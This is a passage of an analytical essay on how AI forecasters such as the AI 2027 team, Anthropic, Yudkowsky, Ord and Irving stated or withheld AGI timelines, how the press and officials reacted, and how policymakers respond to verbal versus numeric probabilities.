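| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Kokotajlo had made much larger revisions before he was famous. His median forecast was roughly 2070 in 2018, 2050 in early 2020 and 2030 by the end of 2020.

In November 2025 he wrote on X that progress seemed somewhat slower than in the scenario, and that he now said "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though". The team then released a new forecasting model, and in January newspapers reported that he had pushed back the date by which AI might destroy humanity. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that the team had moved autonomous coding from 2027 to the early 2030s and now expected superintelligence in 2034. The article did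 mention that 2027 had been a "most likely" guess and that some of the team had expected later dates.

Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI had moved by about two and a half years, though a reader who saw 2027 replaced by 2034 would conclude that his forecast had changed by seven. Much of the difference came from comparing a mode with a median. The 2034 figure was also for superintelligence, a later milestone than AGI, and it came from the default settings of the team's website, which used Lifland's assumptions.

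The team published a correction and accepted part of the blame for not displaying its old medians or its new mode prominently. It changed the website's default to Kokotajlo's assumptions and added a paragraph about uncertainty to the scenario's foreword. Voss still repeated the mistake in October 2026, in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*, telling readers of a small AI news site that Kokotajlo had moved his median from 2027 to 2034. By then the team had twice moved its dates earlier.

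Early caution softened the loss of trust in the vaccine experiments, but most newspaper readers had never seen Kokotajlo's 40%.

Marcus had called the scenario "a work of fiction" when it came out. After Kokotajlo's November post, Marcus argued in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that the United States had built its AI policy, and was rebuilding its economy, around an idea nobody had soundly analysed. According to Marcus, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan was angry at having been misled.

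Marcus was right that a story this detailed will almost certainly not happen exactly as written, which the authors would probably accept. But he also stated flatly that AGI would not arrive in 2027 or during Donald Trump's second term, a forecast with less stated uncertainty than the one he was attacking. He claimed that Kokotajlo now agreed that AGI probably wouldn't come this decade, although a median of "around 2030" puts the chance of that close to even.

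### Back to 2027

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that if progress continued at 65% of the scenario's pace, the period from full automation of coding to superintelligence, which the scenario places in 2027, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. In April's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) brought their medians forward by about a year and a half, mainly because AI had improved at programming faster than they expected. In the subtitle, they reminded readers that they had promised to update in both directions. In August's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) moved the dates slightly earlier again.

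The biggest change followed a report that METR published on 5 November, after 11 weeks of studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. The Chinese news article *前OpenAI研究员改口* (凤凰网, 2026) gives the main figures. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had been improving on a combined set of tests about 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI's contribution to the research explained about 80% of the extra speed. Since 80% of 0.9 is about 0.7, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its earlier level.

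In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that this was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. It surprised them too. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had given a less than 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

A five-month lead on this measure is compatible with having lagged on others. The 65% figure averages many predictions, including test scores and company finances, while the new comparison covers only how much AI speeds up AI research and depends on METR's guess about AI's share. METR's estimate of the overall speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests. Still, the speed-up matters more than most of the other measures because it drives the scenario's intelligence explosion.

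In the November update, all the forecasters expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They define this as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Their estimates of the chance of full AGI before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%. Kokotajlo had started at about 40% in April 2025, so after the revisions and the headlines about a delay, the team's forecast was back near his first one.

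Later that month Kokotajlo discussed his forecast with Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. They considered the chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, gives Kokotajlo's estimate as above 50% and Erdil's as around 20%, though Erdil said 10% to 20% in the conversation. They disagreed mainly about whether AI could keep making research much more efficient without more chips and new data. Erdil thinks the evidence that it could is too weak, and his median forecast for full automation is 2040. But they agreed that their probabilities were not hugely different and that society needed a plan either way.

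The podcast also shows how a forecaster's hedges can be lost when someone else summarizes them. Kokotajlo said that full automation of AI research was "slightly more likely than not in 2027", but might come in 2028 or 2029. Patel's written introduction said, "Daniel, of course, expects superintelligence next year." Patel also introduced Kokotajlo as believing that AI would probably kill everyone within a few years. Kokotajlo immediately corrected him, saying he expected humans to lose control of AI unless companies slowed down substantially, but did not think that everyone would probably be dead.

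### What the date gained and what it cost

*AI 2027* reached people who rarely read AI forecasts. Vice-President JD Vance appeared to refer to it in a May 2025 interview, according to the Irish Examiner, and Marcus complained that its talking points had spread through Washington. The attention continued after the revisions. A UK parliamentary committee heard from Kokotajlo in October 2026. In November, after METR's report, *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026), in the defence publication Defense One, reported that experts thought superintelligence might arrive as soon as 2027.

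The forecasters seem to have lost credibility mainly with people who knew the title better than the forecast. Krishnan's reported anger is the clearest case, although the account comes from Marcus, who had wanted people to dismiss the scenario from the beginning. Newspaper readers heard that a doomsday prophet had changed his mind. Krishnan and these readers had reason to feel misled if they thought the authors had promised AGI in 2027.

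People who followed the forecasts closely, by contrast, saw revising them as a normal part of the job and objected to revising them late. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the AI newsletter writer Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with the direction of the November update but thought a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 was somewhat less likely than not. He worried that some people were now treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome instead of a possibility. He also complained that forecasters should have revised months earlier.

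The team could have lost less credibility with everyone else by putting "a 40% chance" beside the year wherever it appeared, though the title might then have attracted less attention.

### Anthropic's prediction of early 2027

Anthropic stated its prediction more confidently in some places than in others. It wrote on its website in March 2025 that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". In the formal submission that the web page summarised, Anthropic (2025) said only that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". Amodei was more cautious still in an essay that the web page cited, writing that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer.

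The company used "powerful AI" to mean systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. They would use a computer as a human worker does, work alone on complex tasks for days or weeks, and control laboratory equipment through digital connections.

In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written in late 2025, Ryan Greenblatt tried to make Anthropic's prediction testable. Greenblatt reasoned that the predicted AI should be able to automate practically all AI research, practically all the remote scientific work of a typical company, and most white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. If AI was obviously capable of none of these by the start of July 2027, the prediction would be false.

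Greenblatt thought the prediction had about a 6% chance of coming true, but gave Anthropic some credit for making one at all. As far as Greenblatt knew, no other AI company had an official timeline for AGI. Greenblatt also wanted Anthropic to define its terms, predict some earlier milestones and admit it if the forecast failed.

Anthropic never attached a probability to its date, so Greenblatt assumed it meant about 50%. On that assumption, a miss should lower the company's credibility less than a success would raise it. Suppose a listener gives Anthropic's 50% and Greenblatt's 6% equal odds of being the better estimate. If powerful AI arrives on time, the probability that Anthropic had the better estimate rises to 0.50 / (0.50 + 0.06), or 89%. If it doesn't, the probability falls to 0.50 / (0.50 + 0.94), or 35%. A headline about a failed prediction would probably hurt the company's credibility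 more than this calculation implies.

Greenblatt also sketched what should happen before July 2027 if Anthropic was right, so that its forecast could be tested sooner. AI would make the company's research engineers almost three times as productive by June 2026 and about five times as productive by September, and would take over practically all their work by December. Greenblatt expected AI to make them only about 1.75 times as productive by the end of the year.

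Progress has since been faster than Greenblatt expected. The trend he used implied that by the end of 2026 AI would complete, about half the time, software tasks that take a skilled person 16 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had reached up to 27 hours, on a newer and harder set of tasks. Greenblatt had also guessed that making engineers ten times as productive might speed up AI progress by only about 70%, which is roughly the speed-up the AI Futures Project inferred from METR's report. By that conversion, Anthropic is closer to the timeline Greenblatt sketched for it than to the one he expected. But the conversion was a guess, and AI may be helping with much more than engineering.

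Greenblatt's prediction, which has a deadline of mid-2027, is still open in December 2026. AI already meets its description in mathematics, where it has solved problems that people had failed to solve for generations, but it hasn't taken over AI research or most remote office work. Even the AI Futures Project, whose predicted dates for AGI are among the earliest, gives no more than a 65% chance of AGI by the end of 2027, six months after Greenblatt's deadline. The prediction therefore looks more likely to miss, by some months or by a year or two, than to come true on time.

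Amodei's wording has become looser. In January 2026 he wrote that powerful AI could be as little as one or two years away but might be considerably further off. *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026), published in June, called powerful AI likely if AI's scaling trends lasted "only a year or two longer". Both statements allow for an arrival in 2028, and he did not say in either whether the earlier date still stands.

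Anthropic may also be able to blame a missed forecast on its own caution. Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. But *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that this will postpone dangerous abilities by only two or three days, so the delay would excuse only a very small miss.

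### Fundraising and false alarms

Marcus described *AI 2027* as "practically marketing materials" for companies that want investors to believe AGI is near. The objection is strongest against Anthropic. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company has raised $141 billion and that its business plan depends on AI that improves AI. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's share filing also lists Amodei's reputation as a risk to the business. His credibility is therefore worth money to the company, which gives him a reason to attract attention with early dates but also a reason to avoid being proved wrong.

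Kokotajlo's group has no such motive, since it wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible. But Marcus's claim was about the scenario's effect, and a forecast can help a company raise money even if its authors want the opposite.

Anthropic's behaviour also makes its warnings harder to interpret. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for AI companies to slow down and acknowledged that people had accused Anthropic of both hype and "doomerism". Two months later, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that the company was developing AI twice as fast as the year before. That finding made the early date more plausible, but a suspicious listener could also take it as proof that the warnings were insincere.

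The other main criticism is that a missed date discredits everyone who warns about AI, including those who never named one. An official who feels fooled by *AI 2027* may refuse to meet the next researcher who mentions extinction. Amodei's complaint about the alarming voices of 2023 and 2024 rests on the same fear. The fear is reasonable, but nobody has measured the damage. The January headlines may have done harm in Washington, but the White House still issued an accord on superintelligence later in 2026. According to Amodei, the accord supported placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, much as he had proposed.

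### Whether being right about the direction is enough

The philosopher Dan Williams, who is sceptical about imminent superintelligence, partly defends these forecasters in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026). He separates their claims about where AI is heading from their claims about speed and scale. The forecasters say that AI will soon automate AI research, surpass human experts and transform society. Williams argues that the best objections show at most that these changes will be slower, more uneven or less dramatic. He considers none of the objections decisive, so he thinks sceptics should allow that the forecasters may be right about the speed too.

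Some informed critics dispute the central mechanism of *AI 2027* as well as its timetable. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, argues against the idea that AI's growing ability to improve itself will lead to a sudden take-off.

Williams's argument is a stronger defense of the forecasters than of their dates. A researcher who said "AI will automate its own development, but I don't know when" would have been just as right about the direction, with no deadline to miss. A date adds something only if it is reasonably accurate or gets people to prepare who would otherwise have done nothing. Speed also matters a lot to legislators, because automation of AI research over two years would call for emergency measures, while automation over twenty would leave time for ordinary legislation.

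### Why the cases can't show cause

*AI 2027* is a famous example because it got attention, so it can't show how often dated forecasts do. Astral Codex Ten mentions two writers who published concrete scenarios of AI's future earlier, L Rudolf L and Josh C, and both are much less well known. Anyone who studied only the forecasts that reached a vice-president would overestimate how much naming a date helps a forecast get attention.

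Kokotajlo also had the advantages of a good earlier forecast, a public break with OpenAI, a popular blogger on the team and an appearance on a major podcast. The scenario was a vivid story, and a story called "AI in the 2030s" might have done nearly as well, or it might have attracted little attention. Nobody can know what would have happened if he had given only a range or said that he didn't know.

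How much credibility the forecasters seemed to have lost also depends on when one looks. In January 2026 the date seemed to have embarrassed them, and by November they seemed to have retreated too far from it. If METR had found that progress was slowing, the same forecasts, made with the same care, would now look much worse.

Lifland is the closest comparison within this case, because he worked on the same scenario as Kokotajlo but his median forecast was three years later. If audiences rewarded caution, he should have come out of the revision with more credibility than Kokotajlo. Instead, newspapers presented the results of Lifland's more cautious assumptions as Kokotajlo's change of mind.

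## What happened to those who declined to name dates or odds

Eliezer Yudkowsky, Toby Ord and Geoffrey Irving have told the public that nobody knows the answers people most want about AI, but each has still given or implied a forecast. Yudkowsky refuses to name a year for AGI, yet has made bets and remarks that imply one. Ord published a range almost a century wide. Irving gave a probability of human extinction and warned readers not to take it as precise.

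### Yudkowsky and the forecast of 2050

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra drafted a report on when *transformative AI* would arrive for Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder of AI safety work. She defined transformative AI as software that could raise the world economy's growth from 2–3% a year to 20–30%. She estimated how large a neural network would have to be to match a human brain, how much computation training it would take, and when the falling cost of computation would make that affordable. Her median estimate was 2050, with a wide range on either side.

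Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied with an imaginary dialogue, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He argued that AGI becomes possible when the computing power available reaches the amount required. People can measure and extrapolate the available computing power, but the requirement falls as researchers learn more, and nobody knows how to extrapolate that. He thought the brain was no guide to the requirement, because AI would use computation in a completely different way. The brain also runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would date AGI by asking when engineers could supply 20 watts.

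Cotra's wide range didn't impress him. He argued that if an estimate has no bearing on the question, neither does a range around it, and that a long report full of alternative calculations will probably make readers trust the conclusion more. Gaertig and Simmons later found a similar effect on a small scale. People followed random baseball forecasts more often when the forecasts included a range.

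Yudkowsky thought the right answer was "I don't know". He called naming particular years "a cognitively harmful sort of activity", and feared that any probabilities he put into words would be worse than his intuitions. He also worried about the effect of timelines on people's mental health. But in 1999 he had called 2020 the most realistic estimate for AI that improves itself beyond human control. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* later cited his record of dramatic early predictions as a reason to give his views less weight, so those predictions hurt his credibility with at least one critic.

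He did concede in the dialogue that his behaviour seemed to reveal a median "well before 2050".

### A forecast that others had to infer

The quarrel resumed on 20 December 2025, when Yudkowsky (2025) asked people in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* to challenge his belief that Open Philanthropy and its allies in Oxford had expected AGI too late, underestimated the risk of ruin, and let those views control their funding.

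One reader of *Contradict my take* on the website LessWrong answered that Cotra's forecast hadn't obviously turned out worse than Yudkowsky's. In 2017 Yudkowsky had bet the economist Bryan Caplan, at even odds, that AI would kill everyone by the start of 2030. In December 2022 he wrote that a child conceived then might have "a fair chance" of living to see kindergarten, which would be in about September 2028. The reader inferred that Yudkowsky's median was between 2028 and 2030. Yudkowsky replied that saying "I don't know" was better than "saying a bunch of wrong stuff". The reader objected that Yudkowsky had said more than that, since he had attacked late dates forcefully and early ones hardly at all.

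The inferred dates are too precise. "A fair chance" could mean 30% or 70%, and Yudkowsky had presented the remark as a caution against the latest AI hype. People also make bets for reasons other than their exact beliefs. But the reader was right that he had made a prediction, because he had already admitted to a median well before 2050, although he avoided being scored by not naming a year.

Another reader supposed that his median in 2021 was 2040, when Cotra's report gave a roughly 25% chance by that year. On that assumption, the two would have the following squared-error scores, where lower is better.

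| Outcome | Yudkowsky, at an assumed 50% | Cotra, at about 25% |
|---|---|---|
| It arrives by 2040 | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| It doesn't | 0.25 | 0.06 |

When someone keeps a forecast private, other people choose the number used to score it. A critic who assumed a median of 2029 instead, or an admirer who assumed 2045, would get different scores.

Neither forecast has failed yet. The reader who inferred 2028 to 2030 thought there was about an even chance that AI able to destroy humanity would come after 2037, in which case Cotra's forecast would look better. AI has since progressed quickly, which favours Yudkowsky's, but Cotra's is about a transformed economy, which could come well after the technology.

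Yudkowsky's refusal to name dates or odds seems to have reduced his influence with Open Philanthropy. He says his critique had "roughly zero impact" on the funder, and that he predicted this and so made no further effort. His scornful tone may also have put people off.

Cotra's report, by contrast, influenced people who disagreed with it. Kokotajlo called it the best thing anyone had written about AI timelines, changed its inputs to ones he found more plausible, and got a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky objected that a method which gives 2030 as easily as 2050 only makes an intuition look rigorous. Kokotajlo answered that working with the model had changed his intuitions. Making explicit forecasts also let Cotra earn credit early. According to one participant in the discussion, the report predicted billion-dollar training runs for 2025, while superforecasters in 2022 didn't expect even a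 $300 million run until 2050.

Ord posted his own numbers on another forum that carried *Contradict my take*. In 2017 he had asked colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to draw their probability curves for AGI without seeing each other's. The eight medians he reported ranged from 2024 to 2079, with 2034 in the middle. These numbers are strong evidence against Yudkowsky's claim about Oxford, although they don't show who controlled the money.

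Staying out of arguments about dates had another drawback. Yudkowsky wrote that he had thought the title *AI 2027* sacrificed credibility, but hadn't complained because he didn't expect complaining to have any effect. Kokotajlo replied that the team would probably have changed it if he had.

### A certain outcome at an unknown date

Yudkowsky and Soares took the same line on timing in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In its online supplement, *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, they separate easy predictions from hard ones. The physicist Leo Szilard could warn the American government about nuclear weapons in 1939, but he couldn't have added that the first would be ready in six years. Similarly, they think it is easy to predict that superintelligence will come, and that it will kill everyone if companies build it with anything like current methods,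 but hard to predict when it will come. They add that not knowing the date is no reason to think it distant, and that governments may have to act before anybody knows.

Several reviewers accepted that the book gave no date but criticized its certainty about its other claims. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, noted without complaint that the authors were unsure of timelines. He objected that they hadn't settled how hard it is to control AI's goals, whether a hostile AI would win, or what society would do in the meantime. He also thought Yudkowsky's estimate, given to a *New York Times* columnist, that he had a 99.5% chance of dying because of AI was probably too high. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* complained that the authors often admitted to stepping outside their expertise but still made "huge, confident recommendations". The Argument's *If someone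 builds it, will everyone die?* said the book proved much less than it claimed.

Quirk, in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, considered the passage on easy and hard calls one of the book's strongest.

The book gives no year for superintelligence, but Collier argued in *More Was Possible* that it depends on AI leaping from below human ability to far above it, too fast for people to learn from their mistakes, and that the authors hardly defend this. Yudkowsky denied that the argument needs such a leap. If Collier is right, the book still relies on a forecast of how suddenly superintelligence would arrive.

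Their call for a worldwide halt to the research may imply a date too, since few people would support a halt if they were sure that superintelligence was a century away. But it doesn't imply a particular median date. Someone who saw only a 10% chance of superintelligence within ten years could still want a halt if they expected it to kill everyone.

The book gives no date by which its prediction could be shown to have failed. Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who run the AI company Mechanize, make this complaint in the title of *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025). They have a commercial reason to want the book dismissed, but readers who doubt its argument do have few ways to test it before superintelligence exists.

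Leaving out a date also doesn't stop audiences from supplying one. According to Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, critics routinely mock people who worry about AI for predicting that AGI will arrive soon. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who shares the worry, answered that the case for worrying "isn't about imminence".

### Ord's range and the trouble with explaining it

Ord begins his 2026 essay *Broad Timelines* by stating that nobody knows when AI will transform the world. He gives two reasons for spreading one's probability across a wide range of dates. The first is that well-informed people disagree, and nobody has good grounds to assume most of them are mistaken. The second is that many of those people have wide ranges themselves.

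He then gives his own forecast for AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that is doubling the pace of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from three to a hundred years away. He suspects that a clever policymaker who had such a forecast explained to them would conclude that the forecaster has no idea, and he thinks that is a fairly good summary. The forecast is still more informative than a refusal, because it gives transformative AI about a one-in-five chance of arriving within five years.

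Ord uses that figure to make decisions. He had thought it might be too late to write another book, since a book takes about five years to have much effect. But if there is only a one-in-five chance that transformative AI comes first, the project keeps about 80% of its expected value. He argues that governments should prepare for early dates as well as late ones. It would be especially tempting, but a mistake, for them to treat uncertainty as permission to believe the most convenient date, or to wait for the uncertainty to clear, which probably won't happen until it is too late to prepare.

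In the online discussion, a reader asked how to explain this to friends who don't think in probabilities. When he told people that he didn't know but that it could well be between 2030 and 2040, they seemed to find this vague and unhelpful. Ord replied that admitting uncertainty is honest and "actually appreciated by many audiences". He offered no evidence that many audiences appreciate it, though the trust experiments partly support this where the speaker gives a range. For policymakers, he suggested saying that leading forecasters "can't rule out" AI of this kind before 2030 and think it will "probably" come before 2040.

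That sentence is easy to remember, but it loses much of what the essay explains. "Can't rule out" could describe a chance of 1% or 20%, and it badly understates the view of Kokotajlo, whose median in the essay is 2030. Ord's median is 2038, so his own chance for 2040 can't be far above half, but many listeners will take "probably" to mean much more. Gaertig and Simmons also found that advisers who said "probably" got lower ratings. "About one in five within five years, and a little better than even by 2040" would be almost as short and much clearer.

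Another participant suggested giving three dates, by which AI has a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of having arrived, similar to how American universities report admitted students' test scores. The reader thought three numbers would confuse over 90% of the people he knew.

Other objections were more about the advice than the wording. One commenter agreed that the range was wide but thought most people should still prepare for early dates, because those are more dangerous and people can do more about them. Another pointed out that AI might double the pace of technology years before it could take over the world, so a single forecast for both was hard to interpret. Ord admitted his definition was vague, but said a precise one, such as replacing 99% of remote jobs, would depend on details that don't matter much.

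The essay was well received in these discussions. One reader called it probably the best thing they had read on timelines in a year, and another said an earlier talk version had helped with an important life decision. These people already read long essays about AI, so their praise doesn't show how a minister would react.

### Irving's coin flip

Irving was chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute before moving to Resolution. On 3 October 2026, Irving wrote in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* that the chance of smarter-than-human AI killing everyone is about 50%. Irving added, "I'm not claiming precision," and explained that the number reflects unresolved fundamental debates about AI. The essay calls for a pause in AI development now because those debates probably won't be settled in time.

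Ignorance alone doesn't produce a figure of 50%, because the figure depends on how the speaker divides up the possibilities. If the outcomes are extinction and survival, someone with no information might give each one half. But if the outcomes are extinction, survival under AI's control and survival under human control, the same reasoning gives extinction a third.

Irving names three things that affect the odds: what AI will be able to do, what goals it will have, and how people will act. If all three had to go wrong for everyone to die, and each had an independent 50% chance of going wrong, the chance of extinction would be 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2, or 12.5%. To reach 50%, each would need about a 79% chance of going wrong. Someone who reasons this way and says 50% is fairly pessimistic about all three.

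A different calculation fits Irving's explanation better. If one school of thought puts the risk at 95% and another puts it at 5%, an observer who can't tell which is right and weights them equally arrives at 1/2 × 95% + 1/2 × 5% = 50%. Unlike the 50% for a fair coin, this figure would change a great deal if somebody settled the argument. A speaker could make that clear by saying, "About 50%, but I'd go to 5% or 95% if I knew who was right." Listeners would then know that the number reflects a dispute, and what kind of research might change it.

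The essay's headline is about not knowing, but the summary *TIME* published with it quotes Irving's 50% and leaves out his warning about precision. Anyone who saw only the summary would think he had made an ordinary forecast. Huang had attacked Hinton the month before, even though Hinton had given a similar warning about his own figure.

Ten days after the essay, Irving and Kokotajlo were witnesses on the same parliamentary panel. The essay may have had nothing to do with Irving's invitation, since Irving had worked at OpenAI, DeepMind and the government's own institute. But the committee evidently didn't think that naming a year or admitting imprecision disqualified a witness.

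### What each gained and lost

| Speaker | Audience | Apparent gain | Apparent cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Open Philanthropy and its circle | No published year to get wrong | Little influence, and critics who chose dates for him |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Book reviewers | Little criticism for leaving out a date | Doubts about how certain they were of everything else |
| Ord | Readers already concerned about AI | Praise, and help with their plans | A forecast they struggled to explain to friends |
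| Irving | Readers of a national magazine | A figure short enough to quote | A disclaimer that the summary left out |

These cases can't isolate the effect of admitting ignorance, since the speakers also differ in tone, reputation and what they want people to do. The reaction to the book is the most instructive, because its authors admitted ignorance about the date but claimed near-certainty on another question. Reviewers mostly objected to the certainty, though they might have been harsher about the missing date if the book had been about timelines.

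### Telling ignorance from evasion

Yudkowsky falls between honest ignorance, where a person has no better answer to give, and evasion, where a person has one and hides it. He held back his intuitions about dates but said openly that he was doing so and why.

People sometimes hide their views, and may do so for reasons they consider responsible. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post recalled a confidential talk in 2018 by people whom Open Philanthropy seemed to treat as senior advisers on AI. The speakers took short timelines seriously but demanded secrecy because they feared that openness would draw others into building AI without convincing them of the danger. This is one person's memory of an unnamed event, but the motive is plausible.

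Yudkowsky suspects that people make softer statements, such as that the outcome is "hard to predict", partly because of what they can say "in polite company". One Open Philanthropy employee, lukeprog, responded in *lukeprog's quick takes* that his own view had been much blunter since 2010. His response addresses the suspicion only in his own case, and an outsider couldn't have learned his view from the milder language common among his colleagues.

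A legislator who hears "nobody knows" could first ask whether the witness would be surprised if AGI arrived next year, or if it still hadn't arrived by 2060. A person with no single date in mind can usually answer both questions; Ord's range, for example, implies an answer to each. A witness who won't answer either is probably avoiding commitment. The legislator could also check whether the witness criticises early and late forecasts equally, since the LessWrong reader thought Yudkowsky had not.

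Comparing what a speaker tells different audiences is a better test for companies. If the head of an AI laboratory tells legislators that nobody can predict AGI but tells investors to expect it within three years, at least one audience isn't getting an honest answer. The same applies to a company that claims ignorance only when asked about regulation.

People's forecasts are hard to infer from their actions. According to one participant in the December discussion, many Open Philanthropy staff directed extra money to scenarios in which AGI came soon, partly because they thought they could do more good in them. An outsider inferring their timelines from their grants would have guessed earlier dates than the staff believed. Similarly, someone might devote a career to a risk they consider unlikely, because so much is at stake.

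In Backus and Little's model, bad experts can copy a good explanation of why the date is unknowable, so giving one helps less than one might hope. A very wide forecast doesn't prove honesty either. Yudkowsky thinks that being plainly wrong in his youth helped him learn, and that a dignified, wide forecast would have let him avoid noticing his mistake.

Forecasters who worry about the effects of publishing a date could write it down privately and leave it with someone they trust, to be opened after a few years. Ord's 2017 exercise worked a little like this, because it preserved what people believed before they knew how AI would develop. A sealed forecast wouldn't help a legislator who has to vote this year, but it would stop a witness from later claiming to have known all along, and critics from attributing an invented forecast to the witness.

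## Whether governments act on uncertain forecasts

A government can fail to act on a forecast it believes, or act on one that its own advisers doubt. In 2011 President Obama ordered a raid on a house in Pakistan where Osama bin Laden might have been hiding. According to KUNC's *In Facing National Security Dilemmas, CIA Puts Probabilities Into Words* (2014), the CIA's deputy director put the chance that he was there at 60%, while other analysts put it at 40%. Obama called it "a 55-45 situation."

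The raid settled the question within hours, but a legislator who acts on a forecast of AGI in 2035 may wait years to learn whether it was right, and has to persuade colleagues in the meantime. Most of the trust experiments measured only what people believed, so the best evidence about action comes from officials who work on other subjects, mainly national security and foreign aid.

### Words and percentages

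Vague wording can lead a government to act on odds that its advisers never meant. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the US military chiefs privately gave the plan about a 30% chance of success, according to Friedman, Baker and colleagues in *Value of Precision*. In their written report to President Kennedy, they said it had "a fair chance". The report's author expected readers to take that as "not too good", but Kennedy thought the odds were favourable.

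Many intelligence agencies still prefer to give odds in words, partly because they fear that a percentage looks more scientific than it is and could push leaders into rash decisions. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser tested that fear in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (2017). Their participants were 407 national security officials, most of them US military officers at around the rank of colonel, and 3,017 people recruited online. In one scenario, the officials judged a plan to rescue three hostages in Syria. Half read the odds in words and half in percentages. The last column of the table shows how people usually interpret those words, according to an earlier review that Friedman and colleagues cite.

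| Event | In words | In numbers | Usual meaning of the words |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hostages are at the suspected site | Likely | 65% | 69% |
| If so, the soldiers rescue them alive | Very likely | 80% | 85% |
| Soldiers are wounded or killed | Even chance | 50% | 50% |
| Civilians are wounded or killed | Unlikely | 35% | 16% |

Among the 199 officials who read only this scenario, support for the raid averaged 5.33 out of 7 when the odds were given in words and 4.52 when they were given in numbers. Support for waiting for more information was 3.14 with words and 4.11 with numbers. The other 208 officials also read about a drone strike and military aid, with odds that varied from poor to good. Numbers also made these officials more willing to wait, but didn't significantly lower their support for action overall.

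Numbers clearly didn't make anyone rash. Whether they made people more careful is less clear, because the verbal version may have described a better plan. By the usual meanings of its terms, the raid had a 59% chance of success (0.69 × 0.85), against 52% (0.65 × 0.80) in the numeric version, and less than half the risk to civilians. However, the officials saw a scale showing the order of the terms, which may have narrowed that gap. Similarly, an official who hears that AGI is "likely" by 2040 could imagine a higher probability than the forecaster meant.

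Giving numbers was harder than receiving them. The same 208 officials estimated the chances that 35 statements about world affairs were true, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014. Those who had to use percentages gave more extreme answers than those who used words, on average 26 points away from 50% rather than 19, and their accuracy scores were 14% worse. The accuracy gap shrank to 6% when Friedman and colleagues scored the words by their usual meanings, and it wasn't significant among the more accurate half of officials. In a later study of 1,894 officials, *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) found that two minutes of training significantly improved their judgements. A committee that wants percentages from AI witnesses should therefore prefer witnesses who have practised giving them.

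Agencies that insist on expressing uncertainty in words rather than numbers could choose clearer words. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, based a vocabulary on how people interpret probability terms. Readers understood it better than the official vocabularies of the UN's climate panel and of US and British intelligence bodies.

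### What wide ranges do to a budget

In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (2023), Vivalt and Coville studied 400 policymakers, aid staff and researchers, recruited mainly through the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. They showed 308 participants the results of real studies and asked them to divide a sum of money between cash transfers to poor families, school meals and further research. The stakes were real but small, since one randomly drawn answer would decide where the money went.

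Some participants saw estimates for cash transfers with a margin of 2 percentage points either side, and others saw a margin of 5 points. The wider margin cut the cash transfer programme's share of the money by 8.4 percentage points, from an average of about 36%. Of those points, 5.7 went to research and the rest to school meals. Raising the programme's estimated effect by one point increased its share by 7.1 points, so the wider margin reduced its share about as much as a 1.2-point drop in its estimated effect would have.

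An official who hears that AGI could come any time between 2029 and 2060 might spend less on preparing for it and more on research. That would be sensible if the research could narrow the range before the official has to decide. But the research may not do so, because part of the uncertainty comes from techniques nobody has invented yet.

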